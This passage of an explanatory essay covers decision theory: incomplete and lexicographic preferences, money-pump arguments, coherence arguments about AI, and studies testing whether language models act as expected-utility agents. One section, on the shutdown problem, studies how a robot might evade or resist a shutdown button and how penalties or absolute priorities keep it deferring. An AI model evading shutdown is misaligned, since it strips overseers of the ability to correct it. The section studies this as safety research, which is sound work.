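The expected utility theorist's best reply is that the robot still has to choose a plan. Many who reject completeness still require that an agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without violating the other axioms. The robot could therefore adopt one function from its set and maximise expected utility, without ever choosing a plan that its preferences exclude. Its choices would then be consistent but partly arbitrary, because it would take the fast plan if it adopted 0.55 for a late parcel and the safe one if it adopted 0.65, and its preferences give no reason to favour either number. The reply therefore shows that an agent can act as if its preferences were complete, but not that rationality requires them to be.

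### Safety first, then speed

Some agents might refuse any trade-off between two aims. A robot could care first about avoiding a disaster, such as injuring someone, and consider speed only when choosing between equally safe plans. Such a preference is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

These preferences violate continuity, but they can satisfy the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence can still be described as maximising expected utility, except that each outcome's utility may be a list of numbers. The agent averages each position in the list separately, then prefers the option with the higher average at the first position where the averages differ.

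Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Their Safety First axiom covers one disastrous outcome. For any lotteries p and q with no chance of disaster, and any probability ε above 0, the agent must prefer q to a mixture that gives disaster with probability ε and p otherwise. They also assume continuity among the safe lotteries.

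This axiom applies only to comparisons with a perfectly safe lottery, but independence extends it to risky plans. Suppose plan X delivers late with probability 0.9 and causes a disaster otherwise, while Y delivers early with probability 0.81 and causes a disaster otherwise. We can describe each plan as a 0.1 chance of disaster and a 0.9 chance of something else, which for X is a certain late delivery and for Y is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of early delivery and a 0.1 chance of disaster. By Safety First the robot prefers the certain late delivery to that lottery, so by independence it prefers X to Y. In general, the agent always prefers the plan with the higher probability of safety and considers anything else only if those probabilities are equal. We can give safe outcomes the utility (0, u) and the disaster (−1, 0), so that the average of the first component is the probability of safety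 minus 1.

If every plan carries some risk, two plans are very rarely equally safe. Suppose one plan has a 0.999999 chance of safety and takes all day, and another has a 0.999998 chance and takes ten minutes. The robot must choose the first. If it estimates the probabilities from experience, two estimates will hardly ever match exactly, so speed will hardly ever matter. In practice, the robot may never leave the mail room, because it plans only to avoid disaster.

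The example from Shakerinava and colleagues avoids this by stipulating equal risks. Their agent moves through a small grid in which leaving certain squares has a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one square, both directions are equally risky, so the agent goes towards the larger reward. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that aims that really can't be traded off may be less common in practice. Ties are more realistic when several plans meet the main aim with certainty, for instance if any of several routes will reach the goal and the agent wants the shortest.

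We could count two plans as equally safe if their probabilities differ by no more than some small amount, say 0.001. But this can violate transitivity:

| Plan | Probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9990 | 60 minutes |
| Medium | 0.9984 | 40 minutes |
| Quick | 0.9978 | 20 minutes |

Medium beats slow because it is faster and counts as equally safe, and quick beats medium for the same reason. But slow beats quick because their probabilities differ by 0.0012, which is enough for slow to count as safer.

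An expected utility theorist would give the disaster a very low utility. If early is worth 1, late 0.8 and disaster −1,000, the robot accepts an extra risk of up to about 1 in 5,000 to deliver early. If that is far too much risk for a parcel, the owner can lower the disaster's utility. Believers in absolute priorities object that any finite utility still allows some trade-off. But if the robot refuses all such trade-offs, it may take all day to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

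### Lexicographic preferences over time

Shakerinava and colleagues also extend these preferences to agents that act over many steps. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, drop continuity, and add a memorylessness axiom like the one in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's earlier work. Under the new version, an event must either leave the agent's preferences about the future unchanged or make it indifferent to everything that follows. Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when there is a lexicographic utility of the form

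u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) × u(τ),

where e is an event and τ is the sequence of events after it. The formula resembles the one for ordinary rewards, but u and r are now lists of numbers and the multiplier Γ(e) is a matrix. Its entries above the diagonal are 0, so a lower priority can never affect a higher one. Its diagonal entries are positive, unless the event ends everything that matters, in which case the whole matrix is 0.

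With a single kind of disaster, the formula becomes easier to interpret. If an event e is neither a disaster nor the end of the process, then

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ)).

Here r(e) is an ordinary reward, and 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability of avoiding disaster from then on. If the robot earns a reward of 5 and then faces a 0.1 chance of disaster, the reward adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the second number. It adds nothing if the disaster happens, because all histories that end in disaster are equally bad.

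Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, even without continuity, these agents have a fixed policy that is best from every starting state and never chooses actions at random, provided the problem is finite and every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1. Agents that maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another lack this guarantee. The theorem does not directly cover the disaster formula, which does not discount the chance of disaster and so has a first diagonal entry of 1.

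### The argument from AI safety

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI systems need incomplete preferences and absolute priorities. They start with a game in which a robot tries to serve a person whose utilities it has to learn. The robot can act on its own proposal, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then approves the proposal or switches the robot off.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 6 to the person and the robot is certain that its proposal is worth 10. If she judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so acting without asking is better. Suppose instead that the robot thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Acting is then worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 6, but deferring is worth 7.5, because she will usually approve a good proposal and reject a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person makes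 mistakes, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her utilities. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only a single best estimate of those utilities never deferred.

Benavoli and colleagues base their case for incompleteness on how the robot learns. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Someone who has to pick between two answers she can't compare may pick the other one next time. The robot will treat the reversal as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They therefore conclude that the robot must allow for gaps in her preferences, for example by learning several utility functions. This is a good reason not to force a ranking on people who have none, but it depends on the claim that people really have such gaps. In their own threshold model, someone with a single utility function can also hesitate and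 reverse her choices.

Benavoli and colleagues base their case for absolute priorities on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. If the agent adds a fixed value for obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. They therefore make the agent's preference about shutting down depend on the person's instruction, and give that instruction priority over every task. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, which means that one value can be infinitely larger than another, so no amount of success at the task can add up to the value of obeying.

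A finite penalty can do some of this. If task utilities range from 0 to 1 and evading a shutdown subtracts 2, a plan that is certain to evade it is worth at most −1, so the robot will always prefer to obey. But when a plan makes evasion more likely without making it certain, a robot with the finite penalty might accept an extra 1 per cent chance of failing to shut down for a task benefit above 0.02, which a robot that gives shutdown absolute priority would never do. However, if every useful action carries some chance that the shutdown will fail, a robot with the absolute priority will minimise that chance whatever happens to its task, and may do no useful work at all.

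## Whether departing from expected utility harms the agent

An agent that cannot rank two plans, or that gives extra weight to the worst case, may simply want different things from an expected utility maximiser. Defenders of expected utility reply that such an agent will do worse by its own standards. This argument does not depend on finding the axioms plausible. Steve Omohundro made it about AI systems in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

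A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. According to the argument, an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. Capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, so they will behave as if they maximised expected utility, even if they never calculate it.

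In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing, however much she values oranges. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. With a consistent price, she would have refused at least one of these trades.

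Yudkowsky regards utilities as consistent prices of this kind. He says his demonstrations are not proofs, and that the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### Paying to go in circles

The best-known example of such a loss is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it had. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts:

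| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. So he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds contract A, and the dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging him $20 each time. The academic accepts every offer. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

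This academic never looks ahead. Suppose he knows from the start that the dean will offer the same three swaps, with a fee only for the last. He can then work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. At the third offer he would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A minus the fee, and he prefers to keep C. So he accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying.

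But the dean can change the offers. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on agents who reason backwards, provided that the exploiter is persistent. In a simpler version, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the academic holds A and the dealings end as soon as he accepts an offer:

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He keeps A and pays $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
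| 2 | He gets B | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | He gets C | He keeps A and pays nothing |

At offer 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A minus $20 and B. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays the $20. He could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers, but he knows that he would not refuse the third.

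Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that backward induction often relies on the doubtful assumption that an agent who has just chosen irrationally will choose rationally from then on, and will trust itself to do so. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the academic could reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. He would take C there, so refusing B at offer 2 would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So if he reaches offer 2 rationally, he must accept it. But then it was irrational to refuse offer 1, because he prefers A minus $20 to B.

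The pump works only against cycles of strict preference, and an agent can violate transitivity without having such a cycle. Suppose someone judges coffee only by taste. He prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but he can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent between the cups in each of those pairs. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle by adding small fees. The coffee drinker prefers three lumps minus two pennies to one lump, because he can taste the difference. He prefers one lump to two lumps minus a penny, and two lumps minus a penny to three lumps minus two pennies, because he can't taste those differences and would rather save the money. The argument assumes that any fee, however small, breaks an indifference, and that he is indifferent between the cups rather than unable to compare them.

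### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes the claim that Omohundro and Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify the preferences that fit an expected utility formula, but they don't show what happens to agents whose preferences don't fit.

Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails. If we offer her 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, she values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she trades a whole apple for it and gets back 0.8 whichever way the coin lands. But her loss comes from a fault in her beliefs, and someone whose probabilities add up to 1 can still be unable to compare two careers.

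Wald's theorem comes closest to showing that departing from expected utility harms the agent. It implies that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that are above zero for every possible circumstance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to agents whose preferences have gaps.

Gaps in preference can lead to losses, as they can for the person who cannot compare dancing with medicine. She prefers dancing with an extra $1,000 a year (A) to dancing at her current salary (A-minus), but she can't compare either with being a doctor (B). Suppose she holds A, and someone offers to swap it for B, and then B for A-minus. She may accept both swaps, since she has no preference between the options in either, and she then has A-minus when she could have kept A. An agent that was indifferent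 between A and B would avoid this loss, because it would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap.

However, her preferences do not force her to make either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she turned down earlier. Under this policy, she won't accept A-minus after giving up A, so she keeps B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces X and Y, where X is worse than A. The policy requires it to choose Y. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight would not have turned down A to choose between two worse options.

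Thornley's critics replied that some theorems do derive consistency from avoiding losses. In one critic's example, the agent has an amount it would pay to switch from any situation to any other, which is negative if it would demand payment, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to move from Z back to X, since otherwise the three switches would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes an amount for every pair of situations, which an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have.

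The same critics thought it unfair to fault an informal summary for omitting one of a theorem's assumptions. They added that others had already noticed that these arguments cannot show that an agent has preferences at all. By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed little about the mathematics. Both accepted that avoiding dominated strategies leads to expected utility only if the agent's preferences are complete. They also agreed that predicting that AI systems will pursue goals requires a separate argument.

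### Whether past choices should matter

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for gaps, in which the agent's preferences do seem to force the loss. Suppose the dancer starts with the extra $1,000 and receives up to four offers, which stop when she accepts one:

| Offer | What she gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dancing with an extra $900 |
| 2 | Dancing with an extra $800 |
| 3 | Medicine |
| 4 | Medicine for $100 less |

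If she refuses them all, she keeps the extra $1,000. She can't compare medicine with any of the dancing options, or medicine for $100 less with dancing plus the extra $1,000. She is also careful, so she avoids a choice that might lead to something worse than the alternative and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to it.

At offer 4 she might choose either option. At offer 3, refusing might leave her with the worse-paid medical job and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to medicine, so she would accept medicine. At offer 2 she can't compare an extra $800 with medicine, so she might choose either. At offer 1, refusing might therefore leave her with $800 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to dancing with $900, so she accepts the $900 and loses $100 a year for nothing.

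Thornley's policy still protects her. If she has refused medicine at full pay, she won't accept it for $100 less, so at offer 4 she would keep the $1,000. If she has refused $900, she won't accept $800. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to medicine or to dancing with the full $1,000. Neither is worse than dancing with $900, and dancing with $1,000 is better, so she refuses offer 1.

Gustafsson's argument excludes this policy by assuming decision-tree separability: the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, so an option she gave up earlier should not affect what she chooses now. The discussion post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions such restrictions even in arguments against cyclic preferences, although it does not defend cyclic preferences.

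The comparison with sunk costs is weaker for gaps than for other preferences. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket would rather leave, so her past choice overrides her present preference. The dancer has no present preference between medicine and A-minus to override. She has to choose somehow, and using her memory of what she turned down to decide prevents a loss.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how AI systems behave, not how they decide. The dancer's case shows why this might be true. If she swaps A for B and then refuses A-minus, an observer could describe her as ranking medicine above both dancing options. If she had happened to keep A instead, the observer would have given her a different ranking. So one utility function may fit everything she does, even though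 her preferences did not determine in advance which one.

### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

We can't necessarily predict what AI systems will be like from an argument about what is rational. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would lead to a sure loss. Predictions about real systems should take into account how often the systems will meet such situations and how many resources it would take to prepare for them.

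We might expect capable systems to avoid money pumps because developers work hard to make systems capable, users and markets favour the more capable ones, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. If accepting a sure loss makes a system less capable, these pressures should remove the tendency to accept one. Bales thinks the pressures will have some effect, but doubts that they will remove the tendency completely.

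One of his reasons is that successful institutions remain open to exploitation. Suppose three members of a company's board rank three projects:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards vote by majority. Either such cycles seldom do companies much harm, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

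A money pump also needs an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has something to trade. Satisfying the axioms does not protect the agent against fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the stock market. Developers might do more good by teaching the system about finance than by removing cycles from its preferences. Perfect consistency across all possible situations is also too hard to compute.

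Bales adds that a system with cyclic preferences might not want to give its successor consistent ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and considers a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

He concludes that developers' efforts will probably move AI systems closer to expected utility, especially in situations that the systems often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he suggests that a machine much more intelligent than people might still look consistent to them because they couldn't spot its mistakes. Expected utility would then be a useful model for human observers, but the machine could still be exploited by another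 machine that could spot its mistakes.

### Allais's choice in two stages

The dancer could avoid a loss because her preferences left her free to choose, but an agent that violates independence may clearly prefer the option that spoils its plan. Allais's pattern, in which people prefer a sure million to a slightly risky lottery but take the riskier of two long shots, causes this problem when the choice comes in two stages.

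Suppose an agent has a 0.89 chance of receiving $1M. Otherwise, it chooses between $1M and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. The agent uses Buchak's risk-weighted rule with the same utilities (0, 1 and 2) and risk function (r(p) = p²) as before.

At the start, the agent's two plans amount to the options in Allais's first choice. Planning to take the million is worth 1 and planning to gamble is worth 0.9901, so it plans to take the million. But if it reaches the choice, it prefers to gamble, because the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is still worth 1.

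An expected utility maximiser would not change its mind, because the 0.89 chance of $1M adds the same amount to both of its plans. For the risk-weighted agent, that chance turns a second-stage million into a guarantee, so the agent loses its reason to be cautious once the chance has gone.

Philosophers distinguish three ways of dealing with such a problem. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best and ignores the possibility that it will later abandon that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it, an approach Edward McClennen defended in 1990.

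Suppose the agent can also pay a fee at the start to remove the gamble, and the fee lowers the utility of the million from 1 to 0.995.

| Agent | What happens | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | It plans to take the million, but gambles if it reaches the choice | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | It expects to gamble, so it pays to remove the option | 0.995 |
| Resolute | It keeps to its plan and takes the million | 1 |

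The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one, but it pays for a certain million that it could have had for nothing. It may also pay money to avoid information. Suppose it can choose between the million and the gamble immediately, or wait for free to learn whether the 0.89 chance came up. If it waits, it will gamble, so it values waiting at 0.9901 and choosing the million immediately at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an aversion to free information among the possible drawbacks of departing from expected utility.

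The naive agent has not yet paid anyone, but Yudkowsky describes how to make a similar agent pay. A coin toss decides whether the agent gets nothing or a prize. A switch sets the prize to either a certain $1M or a 0.9 chance of $5M, and it starts at $1M. Before the toss, many people would rather have a 0.45 chance of $5M than a 0.5 chance of $1M, so they would pay a penny to move the switch. If they win the toss, they would then prefer the certain $1M and pay another penny to move it back.

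This trick works only on people who don't foresee the second payment. It also wouldn't work on the risk-weighted agent above, who doesn't depart from expected utility in the way the trick requires. With r(p) = p², the coin toss multiplies the value of both prizes by 0.25 and leaves their order unchanged.

### A pump for agents with foresight

Gustafsson's money pump for Allais's pattern works even on sophisticated agents. The agent prefers A (the certain million) to B (the slightly risky lottery), and D (a 0.10 chance of $5M) to C (a 0.11 chance of $1M). It starts with a ticket that yields C if a fair coin lands heads and B if tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, for a small fee. The agent would accept either offer.

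Here are its overall chances before the toss, ignoring the fee:

| Plan | $5M | $1M | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Accept both swaps | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Accepting both swaps changes nothing except that the agent pays the fee. A sophisticated agent can see this before the toss, but it also knows that it would accept either swap when the time came. So it would pay the exploiter a smaller fee in advance to go away, in order to keep the ticket it already had.

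The same construction works for Ellsberg's urn, where people prefer the bets whose chances they know. The agent starts with a bet on black if the coin lands heads and a bet on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, exactly one of these bets would win, so the chance of winning is 1/2. After the toss, the agent would pay to swap a bet on black for one on red, or a bet on "red or yellow" for one on "black or yellow". The chance of winning with these swaps is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, which is again 1/2.

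Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that agents who either avoid or seek out unknown probabilities are open to money pumps under general conditions. Their argument doesn't assume that agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

A resolute agent avoids all these pumps because it compares whole plans at the start, and a plan that pays the fee is always worse than one that offers the same chances without it. Critics doubt that an agent can be resolute without giving up the preferences that resoluteness was meant to protect. When the risk-weighted agent reaches the second stage, it values the gamble at 1.65 and the million at 1. If it takes the million anyway, it acts against its preference. If it now prefers the million because it planned to take it, its preferences have changed, so avoiding the pump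 doesn't show that the original ones were harmless.

A defender can reply that the agent's preferences were always about whole plans. On this view, the gamble would be worth 1.65 to an agent that started at the second stage, but this agent started at the first. The reply is consistent, but it makes the agent's choice depend on a million that it can no longer receive by that route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of resolute choice may have in mind a different kind of problem, in which the agent is not really free to choose at the later "choice points".

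### Hammond's argument for independence

In a series of papers from 1976 to 1988, the economist Peter Hammond turned this conflict between plans and later choices into a general argument for expected utility. The part about independence starts with any lotteries A, B and N. With probability p, the agent will get to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets N. Suppose it prefers A to B.

1. When the agent reaches the choice, it chooses as if it were starting there, so it takes A.
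2. At the start, planning to take A gives it the lottery pA + (1 − p)N, and planning to take B gives it pB + (1 − p)N.
3. The plan it ranks highest at the start must be one that it would carry out.

So the agent must rank pA + (1 − p)N at least as high as pB + (1 − p)N, whatever N is. If it strictly preferred the plan to take B, it would abandon that plan when the time came to choose. This rules out Allais's pattern, but doesn't by itself rule out indifference between the two plans, so it doesn't quite establish the full independence axiom.

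McClennen and Mark Machina deny the first premise. They argue that what the agent chooses on arrival can depend on its original plan or on the risks it has already faced. The sophisticated agent accepts the first premise but denies the third. It recognises that it might not carry out its favourite plan, and chooses the best plan that it would carry out. An agent that enjoyed suspense could deny the second premise, because it would care about the stages themselves.

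Teddy Seidenfeld objects to the notion of consistency behind the third premise and proposes a subtler test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theories that give up completeness or transitivity pass his test, while theories that give up only independence fail it. If he is right, the dancer is in a better position than the risk-weighted agent. This fits the earlier cases, since the dancer could avoid a loss without acting against a preference.

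### Foresight, memory and commitment

No comparable argument exists for continuity. A robot that gives absolute priority to avoiding a disaster would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of it, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The robot does not suffer a sure loss, because each payment lowers the risk of the disaster, which is what it cares about most. It doesn't do worse by its own standards, though we may think it pays too much for such a small reduction in risk.

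For the other axioms, the loss depends on what the agent can do:

| Preferences | An agent that takes a sure loss | What would prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle of strict preferences | Foresees its later choices but can't commit itself | Keeping to a plan |
| Gaps | Ignores options it turned down earlier | Remembering those options |
| Allais's or Ellsberg's pattern | Foresees its later choices but can't commit itself | Keeping to a plan |

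Commitment helps an agent with cyclic preferences less than it appears to in the table. The academic could resolve to refuse the dean's three offers, but he has no best plan to commit to, because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. He can at least rule out paying $20 for A, since A without the fee is better. The risk-weighted agent does have a best plan, and its only difficulty is carrying out that plan. The case against cycles is therefore stronger than the case for independence. It also applies to agents whose other preferences are incomplete, whereas Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and full independence assume completeness.

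A machine's designer can partly determine whether it keeps to a plan. If an owner uses Buchak's rule to choose a complete policy for a parcel robot, and the robot just runs that policy, it makes no later choices that could upset the plan. A rover that replans whenever it learns something makes many such choices. Unless its preferences satisfy independence, it may abandon its best plan or give up resources to stop itself from doing so. But neither machine needs complete or continuous preferences to avoid a sure loss. Both could rank plans by averages using a set of utility functions, or a list of numbers for each outcome, instead of a single utility.

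## Whether language models behave like expected-utility agents

The parcel robot's owner can decide what a late parcel is worth and write that number into its program, but nobody writes utilities into a large language model. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it so that people rate its answers highly. If the model has preferences, researchers have to infer them from its choices.

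Several groups have tested whether language models behave like expected-utility agents, and their results are easy to confuse. A model could rank outcomes consistently without choosing between lotteries by expected utility. It could also do both whenever it is asked about its preferences, without acting on those preferences in other tasks.

### Why any behaviour fits some utility function

It is not enough to look for a utility function that fits, because one always exists. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued, developing a point that others had made before him, that every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories. For any policy, let

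u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy specifies, and 0 otherwise.

If histories in which an agent follows its policy get utility 1 and all others get 0, following the policy has an expected utility of 1, and no other policy can do better. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The academic who paid $60 to get back his own contract also maximizes expected utility if histories in which he makes those payments get 1 and all others get 0.

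Shah concluded that arguments about exploitation don't by themselves show that capable AI systems will pursue goals. One reply is that training favours some utility functions over others. If developers reward systems for their results, one that goes in circles for the sake of it will earn less reward than one that doesn't. This may well be right, but it is a prediction about what training produces, so it needs evidence from trained systems.

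Shah's function can't provide that evidence, because we can write it down only after we know what the agent will do. In an informative test, researchers must describe the outcomes before they see the choices, and the utilities they fit to some choices must predict others. Suppose a model answers "A" to every question with options A and B. If saying "A" counts as an outcome, a utility function fits the model perfectly. But if the outcomes are getting a parrot and getting a horse, no strict preference between them fits, because the model's choice reverses when the options are swapped.

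Even if the utilities predict new choices, we don't know how the model makes those choices. The reference entry *Expected utility agent* warns against confusing "can be viewed as" with "is", since an agent that fits the description need not contain anything like a utility function. The parcel robot, for example, contains nothing like one if it merely follows a policy its owner worked out.

### Consistent rankings of outcomes

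In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to make this formula match the recorded choices as closely as possible:

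P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If the utility of x has mean 1 and that of y has mean 0, each with variance 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a single set of utilities could easily fail to fit the model's choices.

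The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent. If each choice were a coin toss, it would be 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices across three pairs are cycles. So the largest models' preferences are nearly transitive, at least for this list of outcomes.

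The evidence for completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively, but a model that can't compare two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". To look for gaps like the dancer's, researchers could take pairs where the model chooses each outcome equally often, slightly improve one outcome, and check whether the model starts to favor it.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. The lowest figure for any model and domain was 88.9 per cent.

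Some of these comparisons were probably easy. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, reports that the models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But the utilities also predicted 92.1 per cent of the choices between policies, which did not involve comparing numbers of lives. The rankings included preferences that developers presumably did not intend, such as valuing atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

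A third test, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word). Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected investments that were worse in both return and risk.

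However, moving an asset to another position in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a third asset that was clearly worse than another could also change the strength of preference between the original two. The order of preference usually survived, so these effects mattered mainly when a model was nearly indifferent. (Buchanan and Foster call the second condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. Their completeness measure is also different, because it is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on offer.)

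Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can hide effects of position. Suppose a model chooses x 90 per cent of the time when x comes first, but 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for x, although the model usually picks whichever option comes first. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking, but the answer someone gets from asking once also depends on the order of the options.

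The wording around a choice can matter even more. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that every model tested chose a premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, and paying with a gift card rather than from a checking account raised it by 36 per cent.

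A defender of a stable ranking could say that a treat and a routine purchase are different outcomes. That is plausible for the treat, but less so for the gift card if the buyer could spend the same money elsewhere. If every change of wording creates a new outcome, utilities fitted to one set of questions no longer predict the answers to another.

### Choices between lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes. The two values were closer in larger models.

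The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility over the individual candidates. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, tended to have smaller errors in these cases (correlation −0.68).

This match was not guaranteed, because the distances between the fitted utilities come from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, not from its choices between lotteries. Suppose the fitted utilities are 0 for a lost parcel, 0.5 for a late one and 1 for an early one, but the model is indifferent between a late parcel and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of an early one and a 0.2 chance of a lost one. The model would fail the test, yet it could satisfy all four axioms with a utility of 0.8 for a late parcel. So a close match is informative,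 but a poor one wouldn't prove that a model violates the axioms.

A small average error also doesn't show that a model satisfies independence. The risk-weighted agent's values for Allais's four lotteries differ from their expected utilities by an average of only 0.09, but this is enough to reverse one of its choices. To rule out that a model behaves like this agent, researchers need to compare the model's choices across pairs of lotteries like Allais's.

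Another of Mazeika and colleagues' tests used 20 scenarios, each with two possible starting states and two possible endings. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this calculation better. The fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it depended on how likely each starting state realistically was to lead to each ending.

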